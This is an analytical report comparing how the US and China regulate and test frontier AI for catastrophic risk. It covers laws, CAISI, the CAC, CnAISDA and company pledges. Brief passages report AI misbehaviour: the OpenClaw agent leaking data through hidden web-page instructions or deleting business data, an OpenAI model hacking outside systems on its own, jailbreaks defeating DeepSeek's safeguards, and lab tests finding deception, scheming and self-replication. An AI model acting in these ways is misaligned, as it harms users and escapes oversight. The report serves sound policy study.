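China's top leaders do not name any AI catastrophe when they address their own officials. Xi has named one, loss of control, to foreigners, and experts name several in documents for Chinese regulators and companies. A sceptic could argue that Xi talks about loss of control only to foreigners because it makes China look responsible beside an American president who jokes about it.

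The frameworks are hard to reconcile with the sceptic's account, however. If the alarm were only for show, the CAC would have had little reason to guide three editions of technical advice to Chinese developers, or to launch them at a domestic event that few foreigners follow. The leaders are more plausibly vague at home because the Party's centre issues short, general instructions and leaves subordinate bodies to interpret them. The Central Committee issued a clause on AI oversight in 2024, and frameworks that spell out the dangers followed. The silence of the Five-Year Plan recommendations is therefore weaker evidence of unconcern than a similar silence in an American strategy would be. This way of working does not show that the leaders share the experts' fears, and CAICT's ranking shows that the experts themselves disagree.

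Since January 2025, China's government has spoken more strongly than the US government about loss of control of AI. Xi told foreign governments to prevent it, and TC260, a committee under a Chinese regulator, has described how it might begin, whereas Trump compared such warnings with a hoax. The US statements on weapons are stronger, because Trump's own advisers signed the American plan's detailed proposals on weapons and pathogens. In China that level of detail comes from TC260, and Xi has mentioned only "abuses and malicious use".

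## What does each country's law require of frontier AI developers?

Neither country has a national law that requires AI developers to test for catastrophic risk or guard against it. China has far stricter binding rules than the United States about what a chatbot may say to the public. The only binding rules that explicitly cover mass-casualty weapons and loss of control come from American states, whose AI laws the White House has tried to override.

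| Rule | Is it binding? | On whom? | Does it target catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes | Companies serving the Chinese public | No, mainly content |
| China's emergency-response guidelines, 2025 | No | AI service providers | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, 2026 | Only on the state | Government bodies | Only in general terms |
| China's rules on humanlike AI, 2026 | Yes | Providers of AI companions | No |
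| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | The largest developers | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The largest developers | Yes |
| US federal frontier law | None exists | | |

### How a company gets a chatbot approved in China

The main Chinese rules are the CAC's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. They cover services that produce text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot, the company has to take these steps:

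1. It checks its training data. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, tells it to sample each source and reject any in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. It tests the model's answers with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history.
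3. It sends its security assessment to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials run tests of their own and pass the file to Beijing.
4. It launches the service once the CAC has accepted the filing.
5. It monitors what the model produces. If illegal content appears, the company must stop it, correct the model and report to the regulator, which can suspend the service.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so the document has no legal force of its own. But officials use it to judge filings, and a company that ignored it would be unlikely to get approval.

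The standard's 31 risk categories show what the officials are looking for. Eight come under "core socialist values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, seven concern individual rights such as privacy, and two concern accuracy and reliability in specialised services. No category specifically covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack or loss of control. A model that gave out bomb-making instructions could still fail, because the first eight categories include terrorism and illegal content.

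Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, conclude that China's rules "primarily target content-level and security-related harms". They recommend that China also require evaluations of catastrophic risk, which it does not do now. They see the current system as a useful foundation for this because regulators already demand tests before release and set numerical pass marks. This seems right, since officials who can block a chatbot for its answers about history could also block one for its answers about pathogens if the government told them to.

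However, they could do so only for services offered to the public. According to Concordia AI, leading Chinese legal and industry experts wrote in *Science* that the rules exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. A company can therefore train a dangerous model, or publish its weights, without filing anything. Those stages cause the most worry about loss of control and misuse by terrorists.

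China has enforced its AI rules more strictly in 2026, but for reasons other than catastrophic risk. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the change to requirements for labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on analysts' visit to the Shanghai conference that summer, reports that the authorities still focused mainly on information security and political content. It also reports that Chinese labs generally treated safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. If so, the labs will mostly test for what the regulator asks about.

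### The Cybersecurity Law and the emergency guidelines

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 says that the state will support AI research and supply data and computing power for it, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight. The article is in a chapter on the state's role in promoting cybersecurity, and Concordia AI found that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* gives the article a little more weight because it puts AI governance into a statute and gives regulators a legal basis for later rules. Both assessments are right, but the article promises stronger oversight without establishing it.

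TC260's emergency-response guidelines of September 2025 are more practical. They tell companies to form response teams, hold drills, monitor models automatically and notify regulators of significant incidents. Companies grade an incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The examples given for the two highest grades are large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security and a mass leak of sensitive personal data.

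The guidelines cover cyberattacks on the AI system itself. They also cover models that share hacking techniques, but treat this as a content problem. They omit the weapons and loss-of-control risks that TC260 had described in Framework 2.0 a week earlier. TC260 evidently found it easier to describe these risks than to tell companies what to do about them. In 2026, it added an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents to Framework 3.0, but that framework is not binding either.

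### Rules for AI agents in 2026

Chinese authorities began to treat AI agents as an urgent problem after OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer and accounts, spread through the country early in 2026. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, and that the agent might misinterpret a user's request and delete emails or business data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". Zhang and colleagues describe how regulators, citing data security, also restricted the agent's use in government agencies and state-owned companies.

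An agent that wipes a company's records without an attacker's involvement is a small example of AI acting against its user's wishes. The restrictions show that Chinese regulators can act within weeks when they see such a danger. But the restrictions applied to state bodies that used the agent, and later guidance for companies was mostly advisory. TC260 drafted a guide to installing and running OpenClaw safely. A standards body's 90-page report on agents mapped 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that a national standard in June gave agents digital identities so that they could connect with one another, and that it aimed to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses would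 adopt agents.

In November, 20 organisations led by CAICT, among them Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a voluntary convention on AI agents. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, including one on security defences and one on internal oversight. In others, the signatories promise to speed up the use of agents in industry and widen access to them.

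In 2026 China issued binding rules for AI that imitates a human personality, which took effect on 15 July. According to a University of Cologne analysis, a provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches a service, makes major technical changes, or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must also remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and may not offer virtual partners to minors. Two of China's most popular chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, announced that they would shut down their personalised agents on the day the rules took effect. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an observer who thought weak profits were also a reason. The rules aim to protect lonely adults and children, and have little to do with catastrophic risk.

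### China's general AI law

China has no general AI law, and the government has published no draft of one. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, did put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. Scholars have made their own proposals. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined a fourth version of its model law in 2026, which includes a point on the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models. It would require developers of these models to monitor, assess and take technical measures against catastrophes arising from loss of control or cascading failures. A group at the China University of Political Science and Law also called for rules on extreme risks, and scholars at Nanjing University have produced a third draft.

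Concordia AI thinks these proposals make an eventual law more likely to cover extreme risks, but says it is unclear whether or when one will pass. The proposals are good evidence that lawyers who advise on policy consider the idea of covering extreme risks in law respectable, but they are weak evidence of the government's intentions until the legislature adopts some of the language.

### What Congress has and has not passed

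By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Trump had revoked the reporting requirement in Biden's order, and the tests under his own June 2026 order were voluntary. But members of Congress have proposed much stricter rules than any in China's published drafts.

In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part before release, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. The tests would cover dangers such as loss of control and use of the model as a weapon. A House bill of June 2026 would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers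 to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A month later, after an OpenAI model hacked outside systems on its own, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act is probably the bill with the broadest backing. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that duties would increase with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

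Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets, will lapse and need to be reintroduced. The bills are evidence that some members, including some Republicans, are concerned, but they are not much better evidence of what the US government will require than a scholars' draft is of what Beijing will require.

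Congress has legislated on AI through the annual defence authorisation acts. The act for 2025 made it national policy that AI must not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and its risks. Both provisions deal with grave dangers, but they apply to the armed forces and place no requirements on the companies that build the models.

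### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Biden's order and TC260's frameworks list similar dangers, but SB 53 is a law with penalties.

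New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. The text that came out of negotiations with her is nearly identical to California's, with a few stricter provisions.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
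| Developers with the full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duty | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | The same |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when a model crosses one of its thresholds. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The internal-use requirement is particularly valuable because China's filing system does not cover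 models that are never released to the public.

California's SB 53 lets companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its published promises or misleading the public about them, but it cannot refuse permission for a release. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and trivial for the largest companies. The law works mainly through publicity, as an early dispute suggests. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

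Stricter proposals have failed. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and New York's legislators gave up a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that modest bills that mirrored what companies already did became law, while the most demanding ones did not. SB 53 is good evidence that California's legislators had catastrophe in mind, but it required little that the leading companies had not already promised.

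China can stop a chatbot before it reaches the public, but it tests mainly for problems unrelated to catastrophic risk. California's law addresses catastrophic risk, but the state cannot block a release.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, and Republicans in Washington have tried several times to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Late that year, at Trump's urging, Republican leaders tried to add a similar ban to the defence bill, but dropped it when members of their own party objected. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes a $150 million lobbying fight over the issue.

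Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 threatening legal action against states whose laws, in the federal government's view, interfered with progress in AI, as Scientific American reported. A president can order the Justice Department to sue a state but cannot cancel its laws. Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them generally requires an act of Congress. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since that order, was still arguing this in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

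Congress has since considered replacing the state laws with federal ones. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years and brought the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into a federal system. The draft would also have written CAISI into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers. The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the act's narrower preemption and stronger audits in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

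### Do state laws count as evidence of US government concern?

SB 53 is not evidence of what the Trump administration believes, because the administration had no part in it. Trump's attempts to override state laws are limited evidence that he is unconcerned about catastrophe, since a president who was worried might still prefer one national rule to fifty different ones. But a worried president would presumably then ask Congress for a strong national rule, and Trump has put far more effort into removing state requirements than into creating federal ones.

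Any assessment of how much care American institutions as a whole take has to include state laws. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, where SB 53 binds them. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote, which left the states free to act, was also a federal decision. But the vote is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, because many senators wanted to protect state laws on children, artists or consumers.

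Local rules in China aren't quite the same kind of evidence, because the central government can annul a provincial regulation it dislikes. A rule that survives therefore has at least Beijing's tolerance, whereas California's law has survived although Trump opposes it. The symmetry argument is usually about national governments, so it should leave out the state laws. Anyone who makes the argument this way should say that they have excluded those laws, because they are the strongest American evidence.

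*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that American leaders will not take Li Qiang's speeches seriously while Chinese companies have worse safety practices than even xAI, and that binding Chinese rules "at least as strong as SB 53" would change this. That is a sensible test of China's sincerity, but the US federal government would also fail it because it has no binding rules that strong.

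### Voluntary pledges and who has kept them

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also agreed to publish their frameworks for doing this. Zhang and colleagues count 20 signatories, 12 of which had published a framework by December 2025. None of the three Chinese signatories they name (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai) had published one, compared with 12 of the other 17. This is a large gap in favour of the United States, though three companies are a small sample and the 17 include European, Korean and Emirati firms as well as American ones.

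Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed a similar pledge, organised by an industry alliance under CAICT, in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. CnAISDA hosted an updated version in July 2025, with a call for more attention to misuse "in frontier fields". Five companies joined, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was not on the new list. Compliance is hard to check because the companies publish little. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack but has not published the results.

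Companies can also change their published policies. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had written the first such policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that a pause by one company alone would not be useful. The American companies therefore have a better record on disclosure, but that record does not show that they would stop when their own policies required it.

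A company that has not published a safety framework may still be cautious. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published no framework by the end of 2025. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026 the company delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk. China's filing rules did not require the delay, since they do not cover the release of weights.

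## Which public bodies can test advanced models, and what powers do they have?

Z.ai decided for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3. A government can check such a decision only if its own staff can test a model before release and act on what they find. US government testers are better placed than Chinese ones to find a catastrophic risk because leading developers give them unreleased models. China's regulator has more power to keep a model from the public, but it uses that power mainly to control content. Neither government has given any public body the job of stopping a release that might cause a catastrophe.

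| Body | Task | Staff and money | Access to unreleased models | Power to compel or block | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Own staff; supporters want a much larger budget | If the developer agrees | None | Several reports, at least four on Chinese models |
| National Security Agency (US) | Classified cyber tests | Classified | If the developer agrees | Decides which models count as "covered", but can't block them | None |
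| Energy Department laboratories (US) | Classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks | National laboratories | By agreement | None | Methods, shared with developers |
| CAC (China) | Approves public AI services, mainly on content | National regulator with provincial offices | Compulsory before a public launch | Can refuse or suspend a service | Lists of approved services |
| CAICT (China) | Benchmarks, and advice to the industry ministry | Own staff | No known right | None | Some |
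| Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | Research and tests of frontier risks | Own researchers, with government backing | No known right | None | Framework and test results |
| TC260's AI safety working group (China) | Standards | Members from other institutions | None | None, but regulators can use its standards | Standards, not tests |
| CnAISDA (China) | Represents China abroad and advises the government | None of its own in mid-2025 | None apparent | None | No tests |

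### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which kept many of the institute's functions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies. CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to match Trump's term for AI.

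According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the center's staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security. They also compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for back doors in foreign models. They must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which seems to conflict with the need for neutral findings.

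At a briefing in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, supporting the adoption of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Only secure deployment is closely related to catastrophic risk, although a briefing slide is weak evidence of how CAISI's testers spend their time.

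In May 2026, CAISI gained access to more models through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

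Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them. Testing the finished product shows how well the refusals work, but evaluators can test a version without safeguards to see what a user could get by defeating them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

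If the testers found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, they could warn the company and other agencies, but the company could release the model anyway. CAISI's position within the government is also insecure. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over.

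CAISI is also short of money. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers CAISI would benefit from more resources, and that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. Britain gave its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

### What CAISI publishes

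In 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since then, CAISI's best-known reports have been about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for defeating safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, so American testers check political content too, though for the opposite reason to the CAC.

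In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented Trump's new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter to two White House officials that month, Republican senator Ted Budd asked that CAISI be free to publish its research where possible, arguing that more research from its experts would help American AI compete (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

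The pause either did not cover Chinese models or did not last, because NIST has since listed CAISI assessments of two Z.ai models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. NIST has also listed joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute and released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Outside testers can use the guide's method whether or not CAISI publishes its own results.

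CAISI's published reports give the impression that Chinese models are the main danger. There are good reasons to keep some results for American models private, since they may concern unreleased products and could give attackers ideas. But the public can't tell from these reports whether an American model has shown a dangerous ability, or whether its developer did anything about it.

### How the June 2026 order divides the work

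Executive Order 14409 gave security agencies the leading role in cyber testing. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The Commerce Department has the most experience of testing frontier models. Its officials advise on the design of the process, but the order does not name them among those the NSA must consult about particular models, so they have no guaranteed say in which ones qualify.

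A developer that takes part goes through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing qualifies as a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. It works with officials to choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

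The 30 days run until the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. The purpose is to let defenders repair software before attackers have a model equally good at finding its flaws. To the same end, the order requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that checks reported software flaws and coordinates repairs, and CISA to issue binding instructions on protecting civilian government systems. These measures are a sensible response to cyberattacks, but a month's notice would be much less useful against a model that helped people make pathogens, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch.

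Trump wrote that this part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Companies have reasons to cooperate with a voluntary process run by powerful agencies, especially since the Commerce Department used export-control law in 2026 to keep foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. But officials can delay a release only with the company's consent or under another law.

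It is hard to judge how well the process works because so much of it is secret. The White House said in August that it had finished the framework on time. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the threshold is classified but the framework is not. Officials still planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). They had not published the framework by mid-October. The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Secrecy about the threshold is defensible, since publishing it might show adversaries what the NSA can do. Keeping the rest private mainly prevents outsiders from checking whether companies take part.

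The Energy Department has the longest record of classified testing. Asia Society reports that since April 2024 the department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting. They also worked with Anthropic to develop software that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are getting the method through an industry group. These tests began under Biden and directly concern mass-casualty weapons, but they too depend on the company's agreement.

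The September 2026 accord between Trump and the AI companies relies on private testers. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep AI tools from hacking other systems. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Auditors could add to CAISI's limited capacity, but a voluntary audit gives the government no new right to see a model or block its release.

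### Why CnAISDA is a network

CnAISDA grew out of competition among Chinese experts to create a counterpart to the British and American institutes. The best account is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese sources. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about having an institute of their own. After the Third Plenum that July, several groups seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared purporting to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng Yi (also known as Yi Zeng) showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit.

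CnAISDA's members include research institutes at Tsinghua University and in Shanghai, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and CAICT and CCID, both think tanks under the industry ministry. Making it a network meant the government did not have to choose among them. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations, but Singer and colleagues found CnAISDA unusual among the newer institutes for concentrating on catastrophic risk. In a document for the launch, its members called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten human existence.

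As of June 2025, CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, said it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry had provided it. About a year later, Asia Society still described CnAISDA as a network that does not test models itself. Some of its members test models, as they did before CnAISDA existed.

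Singer and colleagues conclude that the state backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions of AI. CnAISDA's design supports this conclusion, because an organisation meant to protect people in China from dangerous models would need testers more than an English website. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues also think that several of the founders are sincerely worried about catastrophe. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. However, the founders' concern can't be attributed to the government, which gave up very little by backing a network of existing institutions.

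CAISI also represents its country's interests abroad, so an international role does not by itself make CnAISDA less serious. Unlike CnAISDA, CAISI also tests models.

### Chinese bodies that run tests

The CAC is the only Chinese body in the table with direct power over developers. Its filing rules require companies to submit a chatbot before its public launch, which in one respect gives the Chinese state better access than the American government has. But the CAC sees a finished product, whereas CAISI can test an earlier version without safeguards and look for abilities more relevant to catastrophic risk.

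CAICT, a state body under the industry ministry, advises and tests but does not regulate. Its main tool is the AI Safety Benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. The original version dealt mostly with harmful content, and CAICT has since revised it as version 2.0. Singer and colleagues report that CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy test for a wider range of outputs, from those that might hurt China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but note that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. CAICT's 2025 test of attack code from open-source coding models is closer to CAISI's work. Both CAICT and CAISI belong to departments whose job is to promote industry, so their superiors have a reason to dislike bad news about domestic models.

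Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution, not a government agency. In July 2025, it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or deployed further until the danger is dealt with.

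The laboratory's researchers applied these thresholds to recent Chinese and American models in a technical report that month, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for doing AI research without human control. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or for deception and scheming. Most models crossed it for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed it for biology and chemistry too.

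These tests are the best evidence that Chinese institutions can examine the same dangers as American ones. The researchers published more about loss of control than CAISI has. Their reassuring result on cyberattacks is out of date because models have become far better at finding software flaws. The laboratory's red line has no legal force, so its researchers could recommend that a company suspend a model but could not require it.

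TC260's AI safety working group is an official standards group that does no testing, but its chairman comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, making it the closest link between Chinese testers and the authorities. TC260 also produced the national standard that officials use to judge chatbots. If the group wrote a similar standard for dangerous abilities and the CAC adopted it for approvals, the kind of testing the laboratory does could have legal consequences without a new law, but the CAC has not adopted such a standard.

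Beijing has its own institute, led by Zeng Yi, which appears to evaluate Chinese models. Singer and colleagues compare it to an AI safety institute for the city. Its existence suggests that local governments support some of this work, but it does not represent the national government.

### Do the people who can test have authority?

Asia Society argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that expertise in testing models and regulatory or political authority are often held by different people. It suggests this gap could hold back US-China cooperation even when leaders want it, because neither side has an institution able to test models, define thresholds for danger and make the government act on them.

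The claim that testers lack authority fits both countries. CAISI, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Energy Department's laboratories can find something alarming, but none can order a company to respond. Chinese testers may be in a weaker position, because Asia Society found no sign that they work as closely with developers as CAISI does, or that they have its links to cyber and biological specialists and classified testing.

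The claim that the bodies with authority over advanced models lack the skill to test them fits China better than the United States. The CAC can stop a public launch but is not set up to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen or escape control. In the United States, hardly any body has the authority. Asia Society itself describes American powers to monitor, evaluate and control the release of frontier models as "basically non-existent". The NSA is a partial exception, because it is highly skilled in cyberattacks and Trump gave it the formal decision on which models are covered. But that decision does not oblige developers to do anything, and the NSA has no similar role for biological weapons or loss of control.

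The Commerce Department is another exception, because it contains both CAISI and the officials who enforce export controls. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, therefore oversees the best testers and a power to restrict who uses a model. He could in principle base export restrictions on CAISI's tests, but that would not stop an American company from selling a dangerous model to Americans. It would also encourage people to read CAISI's findings as trade policy.

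To close the gap, China's leaders could tell the CAC to test for catastrophic risks and to use experts from its laboratories, while the US Congress would probably have to give an agency the power to block a release.

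## What has each government done when caution had a cost?

Both governments have mostly chosen speed when caution would have required a sacrifice. Neither adopted the slowdown that American AI companies proposed in September 2026, and both kept spreading AI through their economies and armed forces. The known precautions that required the greatest sacrifice were American and concerned computer security. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take two leading models offline for 18 days, and by December officials had reportedly asked companies to pause research that might break encryption. Officials took both steps partly because they feared foreign rivals. No Chinese precaution requiring a similar sacrifice has become public.

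| Decision | United States | China | Explanation without catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown proposals | Trump called the danger a hoax | Foreign ministry complained of fearmongering | Rivalry; domestic politics |
| Speed | Faster permits for data centres, wider federal use | National targets for adoption | Economic growth |
| Open model weights | Encouraged | Encouraged | Influence and customers abroad |
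| Chips | Limits sales to China | Discouraged some purchases | Rivalry; self-reliance |
| Autonomous weapons | Wanted non-binding rules | Supports a very narrow ban | Military advantage |
| Paris Call | Did not sign | Did not sign | Dislike of the forum |
| Restricting a finished model | Yes, June 2026 | No known case | Fear of foreign hackers and spies |
| Pausing research | Reported request, disputed | No known case | Keeping code-breaking methods from China |

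### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

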